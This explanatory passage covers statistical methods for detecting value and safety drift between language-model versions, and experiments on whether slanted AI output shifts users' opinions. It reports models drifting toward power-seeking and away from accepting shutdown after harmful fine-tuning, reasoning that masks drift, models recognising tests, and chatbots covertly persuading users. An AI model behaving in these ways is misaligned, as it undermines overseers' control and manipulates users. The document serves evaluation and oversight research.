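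Narrowing can also happen between groups of people. Rettberg and Wigers cite a 2025 experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha in which AI suggestions brought Indian participants' writing closer to Western norms. An evaluator should therefore measure the gap between groups as well as the spread within each. Suppose Indian writers average 0.3 on some scale and American writers 0.7, and with AI help the averages become 0.6 and 0.7. The overall average has moved by 0.15, which might look like a modest slant, but the gap between the two groups has shrunk by three quarters.

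## How can a real change between model versions be told from noise?

Language models answer differently each time, so two measurements of the same model rarely agree exactly. If the hero stays in their home town in 60% of one version's stories and 62% of the next version's, the slant may have shifted, or the samples may differ only by chance. An evaluator may not even know that there is a new version. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes daily checks of 53 hosted models over 23 days, which revealed several changes. In one case, the hosting company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a model twice its size. Such checks are cheap, but they don't show whether a change to the model has altered its slant.

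Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats telling real change from noise as a calibration problem. Before relying on a scale, a laboratory checks that it reads zero when empty and then that it reads known weights correctly. Kaplan did the equivalent for tests of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly, and Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning first, a step the operator can switch off.

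The tests cover three tendencies. Thirty questions test self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require. Another 30 test whether it accepts an operator's decision to stop or modify it. Each question is worded six ways, so each of these two sets has 180 prompts. The third set has 35 harmful requests, each worded one way. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified each reply, and Kaplan compared the share of "aligned" replies, in which the model declined the extra power, accepted oversight or refused the harmful request.

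Kaplan's figures cover safety-related dispositions rather than social values, so they don't show how far any model's slant has drifted or how small a drift an audit could detect. The method can be applied to social values with one adjustment. Kaplan wrote questions whose aligned answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute. Value questions rarely have such an answer, so the evaluator has to name a direction, such as towards staying at home, and measure how far answers move that way.

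### Two samples of the same model

A null test compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no real difference. Kaplan had every version of both models answer every prompt twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Across 40 configurations, the 95% interval for that difference excluded zero twice, which is as often as expected by chance. The interval excluded zero once for oversight and never for harmful requests.

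A biased judge can still pass a null test, because its errors affect both samples equally. Passing therefore shows that the comparison is fair when nothing has changed, but not that the judge's ratings are accurate.

The test also covers only some kinds of noise. Kaplan's paired samples used the same prompts, so they differed only because the model answers differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. An evaluator could check for data noise in a story audit by splitting the prompts into two random halves and comparing the slant in each. Hardware can add noise too, as readings of the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about 3 points between server instances.

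Kaplan first developed the method to test whether techniques for running models more cheaply make their answers worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) included one technique that in theory leaves the distribution of answers unchanged, so any measured difference would point to a fault in the experiment. This check exposed two software faults that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

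### Known doses of change

An instrument that always read zero would pass every null test, so the evaluator also has to show that the instrument responds to a real change. Kaplan trained copies of both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. Earlier research had found that such training can make models misbehave on unrelated questions. Every copy received the same amount of training, and Kaplan compared each one with a copy trained only on correct advice. This comparison matters because any further training can change a model. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell 19 points after training on correct advice alone.

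The table shows the change in aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

Qwen seemed unaffected with reasoning on until 90% of its training answers were harmful, but the same copies of the model drifted steadily with reasoning off as that share rose. Measurements of Qwen's internal activations matched the results with reasoning off. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the measure of power-seeking had already moved 71% of the way through its full shift.

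In a separate experiment with 75% harmful training examples, 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, reducing it from 21 points to 5. Kaplan found little sign that the model reached selfish conclusions in its reasoning and then concealed them in its answers. The drift may have shrunk because the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly.

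Reasoning may not hide a slant in the same way, and it may not do so in larger models. But an evaluator who tests only one reasoning setting could miss a drift in the outputs that users of another setting read. An audit should therefore cover each reasoning setting people use and compare versions at the same setting.

An evaluator could create known amounts of slant by training copies of an open model on stories in which the hero stays in 50%, 60%, 75% or 100% of cases, then check that the measured slant rises in the same order. For a closed model, the evaluator could write the slant into the instructions, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did when they gave Gemma a range of ideological viewpoints. That would check the scoring, but not whether the test can detect the effects of training.

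### A change that the overall score missed

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader set of questions on seven dimensions of behaviour. Training Qwen on harmful advice lowered the overall aligned rate by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so there was no clear change. But the aligned rate fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on acceptance of oversight, although the second result was borderline. If the dimensions counted equally and the other five hadn't changed, these falls would have lowered the average by only about 5 points, which was about the smallest change the run could detect.

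Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight for the main study because these two topics had shifted most, so the first estimates of those shifts are probably too high. With new questions, the measured fall on self-interest was 12 points instead of 18. An evaluator who finds drift on one topic among many should measure it again with new prompts before reporting its size.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same problem in simulated monitoring of a chatbot's quality. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in only one, while separate monitors for each topic did. Pooling is even riskier for slant, because a model could drift left on one issue and right on another and show no change overall.

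### What a "no change" result can hide

Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors, the size of change that a test has an 80% chance of detecting. On self-interest, this minimum was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points for Qwen with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. The test was most precise for Qwen with reasoning on because about 95% of the answers were aligned, which left little variation. On the 35 harmful requests, the minimum was 11 to 23 points.

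Kaplan also scored the same replies twice to measure how much of the noise came from the classifier. The classifier accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability on self-interest, and the models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest. A perfectly consistent classifier would therefore have narrowed the margins of error by at most 8%, while doubling the number of stems would have narrowed them by 29%. These figures cover only random errors, so a more accurate classifier could still be worth having, because a poor one gives the wrong rate however many replies it labels.

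A result that isn't significant can mean that nothing changed or that the study was too small to detect a change. Kaplan separates the two with an equivalence bound, the smallest distance either side of zero that covers the whole 90% confidence interval. For Qwen at 75% harmful with reasoning on, the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the bound is 2.9. At 25% with reasoning off, it ran from −9.2 to +0.3, giving a bound of 9.2. Neither change was significant, but the second result is compatible with a drift about three times as large.

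The same applies to slant. Suppose the measured difference between two versions is 0.02 SD. With 6,300 independent outputs from each, the 90% interval runs from −0.01 to +0.05 SD, so any drift is probably small. With 1,000 from each, it runs from −0.05 to +0.09 SD, so the true drift could be nearly five times the measured one.

The evaluator should decide in advance how large a drift is acceptable. Kaplan set a limit of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale in the first study but set none in the study of drift. A bound applies only to the configuration tested. For example, the Qwen copy with a bound of 2.9 points scored 30 points lower with its reasoning turned off.

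### How many outputs does it take?

For two versions with independent outputs, the number needed from each is

n = 2 × (2.80 / d)²

where d is the difference in SD and 2.80 corresponds to 80% power at the 5% level, as in the earlier calculation for correlations. A drift of 0.05 SD, or about 2.5 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no outcome, requires 2 × (2.80/0.05)² ≈ 6,300 outputs per version.

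Like repeated edits of one post, outputs from the same prompt are usually not independent. If a prompt sets the story on a family farm, for example, more of its heroes may stay. The evaluator therefore has to multiply the required number by the design effect, which *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives as

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of outputs per prompt and ICC is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. With ten outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the evaluator needs about 23,000 outputs per version. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for such correlations tripled the standard errors on one reading test, which is a design effect of about nine.

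Adding prompts helps more than adding outputs per prompt, because a tenth story from the farm prompt adds little to the first nine. If the correlation between outputs from the same prompt is 0.3, fewer than about 1,900 prompts would not be enough, however many outputs were collected from each.

Using the same prompts for both versions changes the calculation. If the farm prompt keeps heroes at home in both versions, its influence largely cancels when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other. Suppose that the prompts' influences on the two versions correlate at 0.9. The number of prompts needed is then

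2 × (0.3 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.7 / m) × (2.80 / 0.05)²

The first term in the brackets is the part of the prompts' influence that doesn't cancel, and the second is the variation between answers to the same prompt.

| Prompts for the two versions | Outputs per prompt | Prompts needed per version | Outputs needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 1 | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| Different | 10 | 2,300 | 23,000 |
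| Different | 100 | 1,900 | 190,000 |
| Same | 1 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| Same | 10 | 630 | 6,300 |

One output per prompt is still the most efficient choice when prompts are unlimited, but good prompts take work to write, and an evaluator who has only 630 can compensate by collecting ten outputs from each. Wang found that when two models answered the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, so averaging repeated answers made the comparison much more precise. However, Wang's questions had right answers, and the correlations of 0.3 and 0.9 used here are assumptions. A pilot study with a few hundred prompts could estimate both correlations for the value question being studied.

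Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, because this changes the behaviour under test. A model that has the hero stay 60% of the time could write the same ending every time at temperature zero, and the measured slant would then be much larger than the slant in what users read.

### False alarms in monthly checks

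If an evaluator checks 40 topics a month at the 5% significance level and nothing has changed, about two will show significant drift each month, or about 24 a year. The chance of at least one false alarm in a given month is 87%. To limit false alarms, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure or a stricter correction to every comparison, including those a user might not have reported.

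A stricter threshold requires more outputs. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, each of the 480 tests would need p < 0.0001, and detecting the same drift would take nearly three times as many outputs. Collecting new outputs for the topics that raise an alarm would take fewer. A false alarm has only a 2.5% chance of recurring in the same direction, so two false alarms a month would become about one every 20 months. But a real drift would have to be detected twice, which lowers an 80% chance of detection to 64%.

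Continuous monitoring makes false alarms more likely. Li simulated the common practice of repeating a significance test at the 5% level after each new score, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing changed. Each test has only a small chance of error, but the running average fluctuates, and each new score is another chance for it to cross the significance threshold.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each new score that the average has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator who reports a change only when the stake reaches 20 can therefore look after every score and stop at any time, while keeping the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%.

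Slow drift calls for a method that accumulates evidence. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends monitoring deployed models with the methods factories use to notice that a machine is going out of adjustment. One of these is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM:

new sum = max(0, old sum + z − 0.5)

Here z is the month's slant minus its reference value, in standard errors. Subtracting 0.5 from z each month keeps chance variation from building up, and the chart raises an alarm when the sum passes 5. If z is 1.2 every month, no single month is significant, but the sum grows by 0.7 a month and passes 5 in the eighth. A second sum with the sign of z reversed detects drift in the other direction.

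JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, a guide from a statistics software company, compares the CUSUM chart with an ordinary chart that tests each reading separately. After a shift of half a standard error, the CUSUM chart raises an alarm after 38 readings on average, and the ordinary chart after 155. The CUSUM chart also gives slightly fewer false alarms, one in 465 readings compared with one in 370. With monthly readings on 40 topics, that would be about one false alarm a year. Thirty-eight monthly readings take more than three years, so an evaluator who cares about shifts that small should collect more outputs each month or check more often.

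### Small steps that each pass

Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a large drift. Suppose the slant grows by 0.01 SD with every release, and the evaluator compares 6,300 independent outputs from each version. The chance of detecting any given step is about 9%. After ten releases the slant has moved 0.10 SD, or more than five standard errors, and a comparison with the first version would almost certainly reveal it.

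Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep: each new drug is slightly worse than the last one approved, so quality gradually falls. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software. One proposed update lowered the share of sick patients detected by 2.5 percentage points and raised the share of healthy patients cleared by 1.25. The next did the reverse, so each pair of updates lowered both shares by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version let both shares fall well below where they started.

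Comparing only with the first version has a different weakness. In another simulation, the software improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. Because it was far better than the original by then, even large declines passed the test. Similarly, a company could reduce a slant from 0.30 SD to 0.05 SD, let it rise to 0.25 SD, and still report an improvement on the original.

The policies that worked best against bio-creep required each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. For a chatbot, the evaluator could compare each release with the previous version, the first version and the least slanted one so far. The evaluator would need to keep the outputs of old versions, since the company may withdraw the models.

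### When the judge changes too

Switching to a new version of the AI judge can change scores in a way that looks like drift in the model under test. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), old and new versions of three judges scored the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about 0.3 SD, six times the drift of 0.05 SD in the sample-size example. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments on each one, so someone who read only the comments might not have noticed the problem.

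If a new judge adds roughly the same amount to every score, the evaluator can subtract that amount. If it ranks the texts differently from the old judge, the evaluator has to score the old outputs again. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score is useless. Zhang and Yang suggest checking for all three problems with about 200 calls before switching judges.

A company may also update its judge without notice. Li recommends an anchor set, a fixed collection of texts with human labels that the judge rescores at regular intervals. Since the texts and labels never change, a change in the scores must come from the judge. In tests with a real change of judge version, this method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

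As Kaplan argues, a judge needn't be more capable than the model it tests if its blind spots are the same before and after the change, because they then cancel. But the judge's errors may differ between versions, as they did between models in Fiedler's biology test. Human labels on a sample from both versions would reveal such a difference. A null test or an anchor set would not, because neither includes the new version's writing alongside the old version's.

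### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Kaplan notes that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. Two AI judges gave Kaplan's own prompts an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test.

Test awareness didn't seem to distort Kaplan's results. Answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted as much as answers to the others. Qwen's reasoning mentioned testing most often, on 75% of prompts, when Kaplan placed 100 examples of harmful advice in the conversation, and its answers didn't drift then. But Kaplan studied drift that was a side effect of training, so the results don't show what would happen if a model were deliberately hiding a change.

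Slant audits can partly avoid the problem by using requests for stories or edits, which look more like ordinary use than a political questionnaire does. Using requests sampled from real users would reduce the risk further. The risk is greatest when versions differ in how often they identify a prompt as a test, because a new version could then appear to have lost a slant that its users still encounter.

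## Do people who use a slanted model change their beliefs?

To test whether slanted output changes beliefs, researchers have randomly assigned people to use models with different slants or no model. In several of these experiments, the model was a writing assistant.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how the text might continue whenever they paused, and they could accept the suggestion word by word or keep typing. The model had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society for half of these participants, and that it is bad for the other half.

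Overall, each assistant moved the posts by 0.5 SD towards its slant. People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Those who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those who used the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Some participants may have accepted suggestions just to finish quickly, but the posts of those who took four to six minutes still moved by 0.34 SD.

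In a survey afterwards, 35% of participants who had written alone said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant, a difference of 0.22 SD. The critical assistant moved answers by 0.19 SD in the other direction. Opinions moved less than half as far as the posts did, so a researcher who judged beliefs by the posts would have overestimated the change.

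Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. They asked afterwards what participants had thought beforehand, and even these recollections differed between groups by 0.14 SD. Random assignment makes the groups comparable without an earlier measurement, but the researchers couldn't tell which individuals had changed their minds.

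Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, published two experiments in March 2026, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. The attitudes of those who saw suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing without help. The list had a weaker effect, so new arguments can't account for all of the shift.

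Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. Participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so this comparison is not fully random. However, in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none probably started further from its position than average. That would make a shift towards the assistant harder to find, which makes the result more convincing.

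In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the suggested position, while the control group did not.

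Williams-Ceci gives three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from what they have written, or have the assistant's arguments fresh in their minds. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with an opinionated assistant switch from recalling their own ideas to evaluating the assistant's. That could explain why people's opinions shifted even when they accepted none of the assistant's text. In the 2023 experiment, the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, so it seems unlikely that the assistant persuaded people gradually.

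These assistants leaned much further than most models do by default. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences that GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side and another 8% were balanced, so the supporting sentences outnumbered the opposing ones by at least 80 percentage points. A model that took one side in 60% of its sentences and the other in 40% would have a gap of 20 points. If the effect on opinions were proportional to this gap, the model would shift them by

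0.22 × 20/80 ≈ 0.055 SD

The change in users' beliefs may not be proportional to the model's slant. Researchers could check by giving different groups assistants that favour one side in 55%, 60%, 75% and 90% of their sentences.

### Did people notice?

Most participants in the 2023 experiment did not notice the slant. Only 10% of those whose views matched the assistant's said that its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those whose views it contradicted, 30% said so, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, which means that few could have changed their answers to please the researchers.

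Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the model's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying "nothing helped". *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites a similar finding by Fisher and colleagues that recognising a partisan model's bias did little to reduce its influence.

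Warnings worked better in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, where ChatGPT argued openly and people could see which statements to distrust. A writing assistant's suggestions become part of the person's own text, where they are harder to discount. The warnings differed too, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's gave people a partisan reason to be suspicious. The experiments differ in too many ways for us to tell which difference mattered.

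### Reading answers that nobody designed to persuade

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) examines a slant more like one that a company hasn't noticed. The researchers compared Wikipedia's accounts of two events with summaries by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The events were the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a historian and teacher, but did not ask for a political angle.

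The 1,912 American participants each read summaries of both events, then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 SD. When the researchers had GPT-4o write from a liberal perspective, the difference from Wikipedia was 0.28 SD, twice the difference for the default summaries. Summaries from a conservative perspective moved opinions 0.13 SD the other way.

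The estimated effect of the default summaries, 0.14 SD, is uncertain. There were four kinds of summary, so each group had about 478 people, and the standard error of a difference between two groups is about √(2/478) = 0.065 SD. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.27 SD. A study of this size would usually detect only effects of 0.18 SD or more, so 0.14 SD may well be an overestimate.

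The results by ideology are another reason to be cautious about the overall effect. Compared with Wikipedia, the default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. The average effect can't be real if the effect is zero in every group, so either the groups were too small to show a real effect or the overall result was a false positive.

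The texts also differed in more than slant. If GPT-4o explained the strikers' demands more clearly than Wikipedia did, readers might have responded to the clarity rather than the slant. The study is still unusually relevant because it connects a model's ordinary output to readers' opinions when no one was trying to persuade them. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell calls the effects modest but says they "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. Testing that would require repeated exposure, but Shu and colleagues measured opinions immediately after each summary.

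Default advice can also change behaviour. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026. They randomly assigned each person to learn the actual rate of past inflation, to talk with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes, both, or neither. People mostly asked the assistant about their household budgets, and it generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of economics and their explanations of why prices rise stayed largely the same.

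A survey of beliefs alone would have missed this effect. Whether the advice is slanted depends on the baseline, since human financial advisers might also have told these households to cut back.

Other experiments used output that contained no argument. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of a biased AI system. When the system disagreed, they changed their answer 33% of the time, and using the system made their own judgements more biased. Value questions differ from quick judgements of faces because people may have held their views on them for years.

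*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* is closer to the audits of fiction. Its participants chose traits for male and female characters. Character descriptions from GPT-3.5 made their choices more stereotyped when the descriptions followed gender stereotypes, and less so when they contradicted them. The researchers compared choices made with and without AI help, so some participants may have followed the AI's lead without changing what they believe about men and women.

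### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the topic, made sure people saw the slanted text and asked for opinions soon afterwards. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's earlier view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

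Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. One open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, equivalent to 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument about politics.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, analysed 18,978 conversations and found that AI systems changed minds more effectively than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. But it is fair to criticise such research on open persuasion, because the participants have agreed to have the conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that nothing comparable has appeared outside the laboratory. Simon (2026), in *AI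 is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that real-world influence may be harder to achieve. Neither argument is very informative about slant, because a shift of 0.03 SD would not be visible without a controlled study. It is therefore only weak evidence against such a shift that nobody has noticed one.

The figure of 0.034 SD is an average over everyone in the group, including anyone whose conversations never touched on the policy:

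average effect = share of people with whom the topic arose × average effect on those people

The small average effect could mean that the topic came up with few participants, or that it came up with everyone and covert argument hardly worked. If it came up with 10% of them, covert argument shifted those people by 0.34 SD, almost as much as the open conversation did. The average is the right figure for predicting how such a chatbot would change opinion on this one policy. But for subjects that people discuss with chatbots every week, such as work or relationships, the effect would be much larger if the first explanation is right.

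### How many people would it take?

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD, a simple comparison of two groups needs

2 × (2.80 / 0.034)² ≈ 13,600 people in each group

Asking people the same questions before the experiment reduces the number of people needed, because their earlier answers predict much of the variation in their later ones. If the earlier answers explain 75% of the variance, the study needs only a quarter as many people, or about 3,400 per group. That would require a correlation of 0.87 between the two sets of answers, which is high for a single question but realistic for the average of several. With a correlation of 0.7, the study would need about 6,900 people per group.

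Velez and colleagues had roughly 1,050 people per group if the groups were equal. If earlier answers explained 75% of the variance, the standard error would be about 0.022 SD and the 95% interval would run from −0.01 to +0.08 SD. That interval would include both zero and an effect twice as large as the one they found. It would exclude anything close to 0.36 SD, so the evidence for a difference between covert and open persuasion is much stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the covert effect.

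Studies of slant can gain precision by asking about many related topics. Suppose a model leans the same way on 20 questions and moves opinion on each by 0.034 SD. If people's answers to different questions correlate at 0.2, the SD of their 20-question average is 0.49 times the SD of a single answer. The average therefore shifts by 0.034/0.49 = 0.07 SD. Even without data on people's earlier answers, detecting this shift would take about 3,300 people per group, compared with 13,600 for a single question.

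### What an eight-week trial leaves out

The 1-point shift in the field experiment does not predict how a slanted chatbot would affect an election, because the experiment's chatbot argued against each user's existing view of the policy. With equal numbers of supporters and opponents, the chatbot would have had no overall slant, and average opinion would not have moved even if it had been very persuasive. A slanted model pushes everyone the same way, including people who already agree with it and have less room to move.

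The chatbot also made arguments. A slant in emphasis or in the plots of stories might have less effect, because it gives people no new reasons to change their minds, or more, because it gives them no argument to dispute. Simon defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and a reader can't inspect a pattern spread across a thousand stories.

Eight weeks is also short compared with the years over which Gerbner expected television to influence viewers. How much a small effect could grow depends on how quickly it fades, and the best evidence on fading comes from studies of open persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that a conversation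 about immigration initially moved opinion by 0.363 scale points, of which 0.206 (57%) remained after five weeks.

If every eight weeks of covert argument adds 0.034 SD, and half of the accumulated shift fades over the next eight weeks, the total can never exceed 0.034/(1 − 0.5) = 0.068 SD. If nothing fades, the shift reaches 0.22 SD after a year and 1.1 SD after five. It is hard to believe that the shift would keep growing at the same rate for five years, but the result at eight weeks would be the same in both cases. Surveying people again several months after they stopped using the chatbot would show which is closer to the truth.

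### When edited posts influence other people

An experiment on individuals also misses any effect on the people they talk to. Tsirtsis and colleagues took the slants they had measured in AI-edited posts and used a mathematical model to estimate what might happen if those posts circulated on a social network. Opinions in the model run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and everyone updates theirs in rounds:

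new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they read

λ is a person's stubbornness. Someone with λ = 1 never changes, while someone with λ = 0 simply adopts the average of what they read. In the simplest version of the model, AI edits every post before anyone sees it:

opinion in the edited post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here ν is the opinion the AI pulls every post towards, and m is the weight on the writer's own opinion. With m = 0.8, an edit moves a post a fifth of the way from the writer's opinion to ν.

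For example, suppose everyone starts at 0.40, with λ = 0.3, m = 0.8 and ν = 0.90. The AI edits posts that express 0.40 to express 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.50, a one-off bias of 0.10. People read these posts and move to 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.47. Their next posts express 0.47, which the AI edits to 0.556, and readers move to 0.51. Opinions eventually settle at 0.56. Without the AI, they would have stayed at 0.40.

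Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the final shift in average opinion is the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

which is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 1.6 in this example. The proof assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others, in total, as others have on them. The factor depends heavily on λ, and stubborn enough people make the final shift smaller than the one-off bias.

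| Stubbornness (λ) | Amplification factor when m = 0.8 | Final shift from a one-off bias of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The researchers also ran simulations on real networks, including one of about 80,000 Twitter users with 1.7 million follower connections. Some simulated users had Gemma 3 12B edit all their posts, and the effect of each edit followed the pattern in the audit. When 60% of users did this, average opinion on abortion always moved toward Gemma's slant. The final shift was up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias.

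That maximum is an extreme case. In the formula, the factor can reach 8.9 only if λ is about 0.1 or lower, and the formula is only a rough guide to simulations with more realistic edits. Also, if edits push some posts up and others down, the average one-off bias may be close to zero, so even a modest final shift would be many times larger.

These results come from a model rather than from observing people. Its rule for how people influence each other comes from an older model by Friedkin and Johnsen, which has some support from experiments and real-world data. But Tsirtsis and colleagues chose the values of λ for their simulations rather than measuring how stubborn people are when they read AI-edited posts. Their simulated users read about the same topic in every round, whereas a real user might see a post about abortion once a week. The model also assumes that readers take an edited post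 as the writer's real opinion. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* gives that assumption some support, since AI assistance changed the impressions readers formed of writers.

The model could understate the effect because it includes only the opinion changes that come from reading posts. The co-writing experiments suggest that a slanted assistant also changes the opinion of the person who is writing.

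The field experiment and the network model concern different routes of influence, so they don't contradict each other. The experiment covered people's own use of a chatbot, and its participants' friends presumably kept using whatever they used before. Multiplying the experiment's 0.034 SD by the model's 1.6 or 8.9 would be a mistake, because the model's factor applies to a bias in posts, while 0.034 SD is already a change in attitudes.

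The experiment deserves more weight for now because it measured people. It also gives some reason to doubt the larger amplification factors. With λ = 0.3, each person takes 70% of their opinion from what others post. That is hard to reconcile with a shift of 0.034 SD after eight weeks, unless the topic rarely came up. If real people are closer to λ = 0.9, the network would reduce a slant to about a tenth of its original size.

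### Which designs could settle the question?

The most direct test is to randomly assign people to versions of a model that differ in slant, let them use their version normally for months, and survey their beliefs before and after. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned people to chatbots from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so this kind of random assignment is practical, but its chatbots were instructed to argue for a position. A study of slant would leave out that instruction and compare the slant of the versions' ordinary answers.

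Two released versions usually differ in tone, accuracy and length as well as slant. A company could isolate the slant by giving one model two sets of instructions. Researchers could also ask participants about topics on which the versions don't differ in slant. If opinions on those topics shifted too, something other than the slant would be the likely cause. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit 3,400 volunteers per group. However, it would have to tell them that their chatbot's answers might lean one way, and some might then read the answers more critically.

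Randomly assigning individuals can't detect effects that spread from one person to another. If people in the control group read posts written with the slanted version, their opinions will shift too, and the measured difference will shrink. To include this kind of influence, a company could release the new version to whole communities at different times, in random order. Cable television also reached different parts of India at different times, but the places that got it early may have differed from the others from the start. Randomizing the order addresses that concern.

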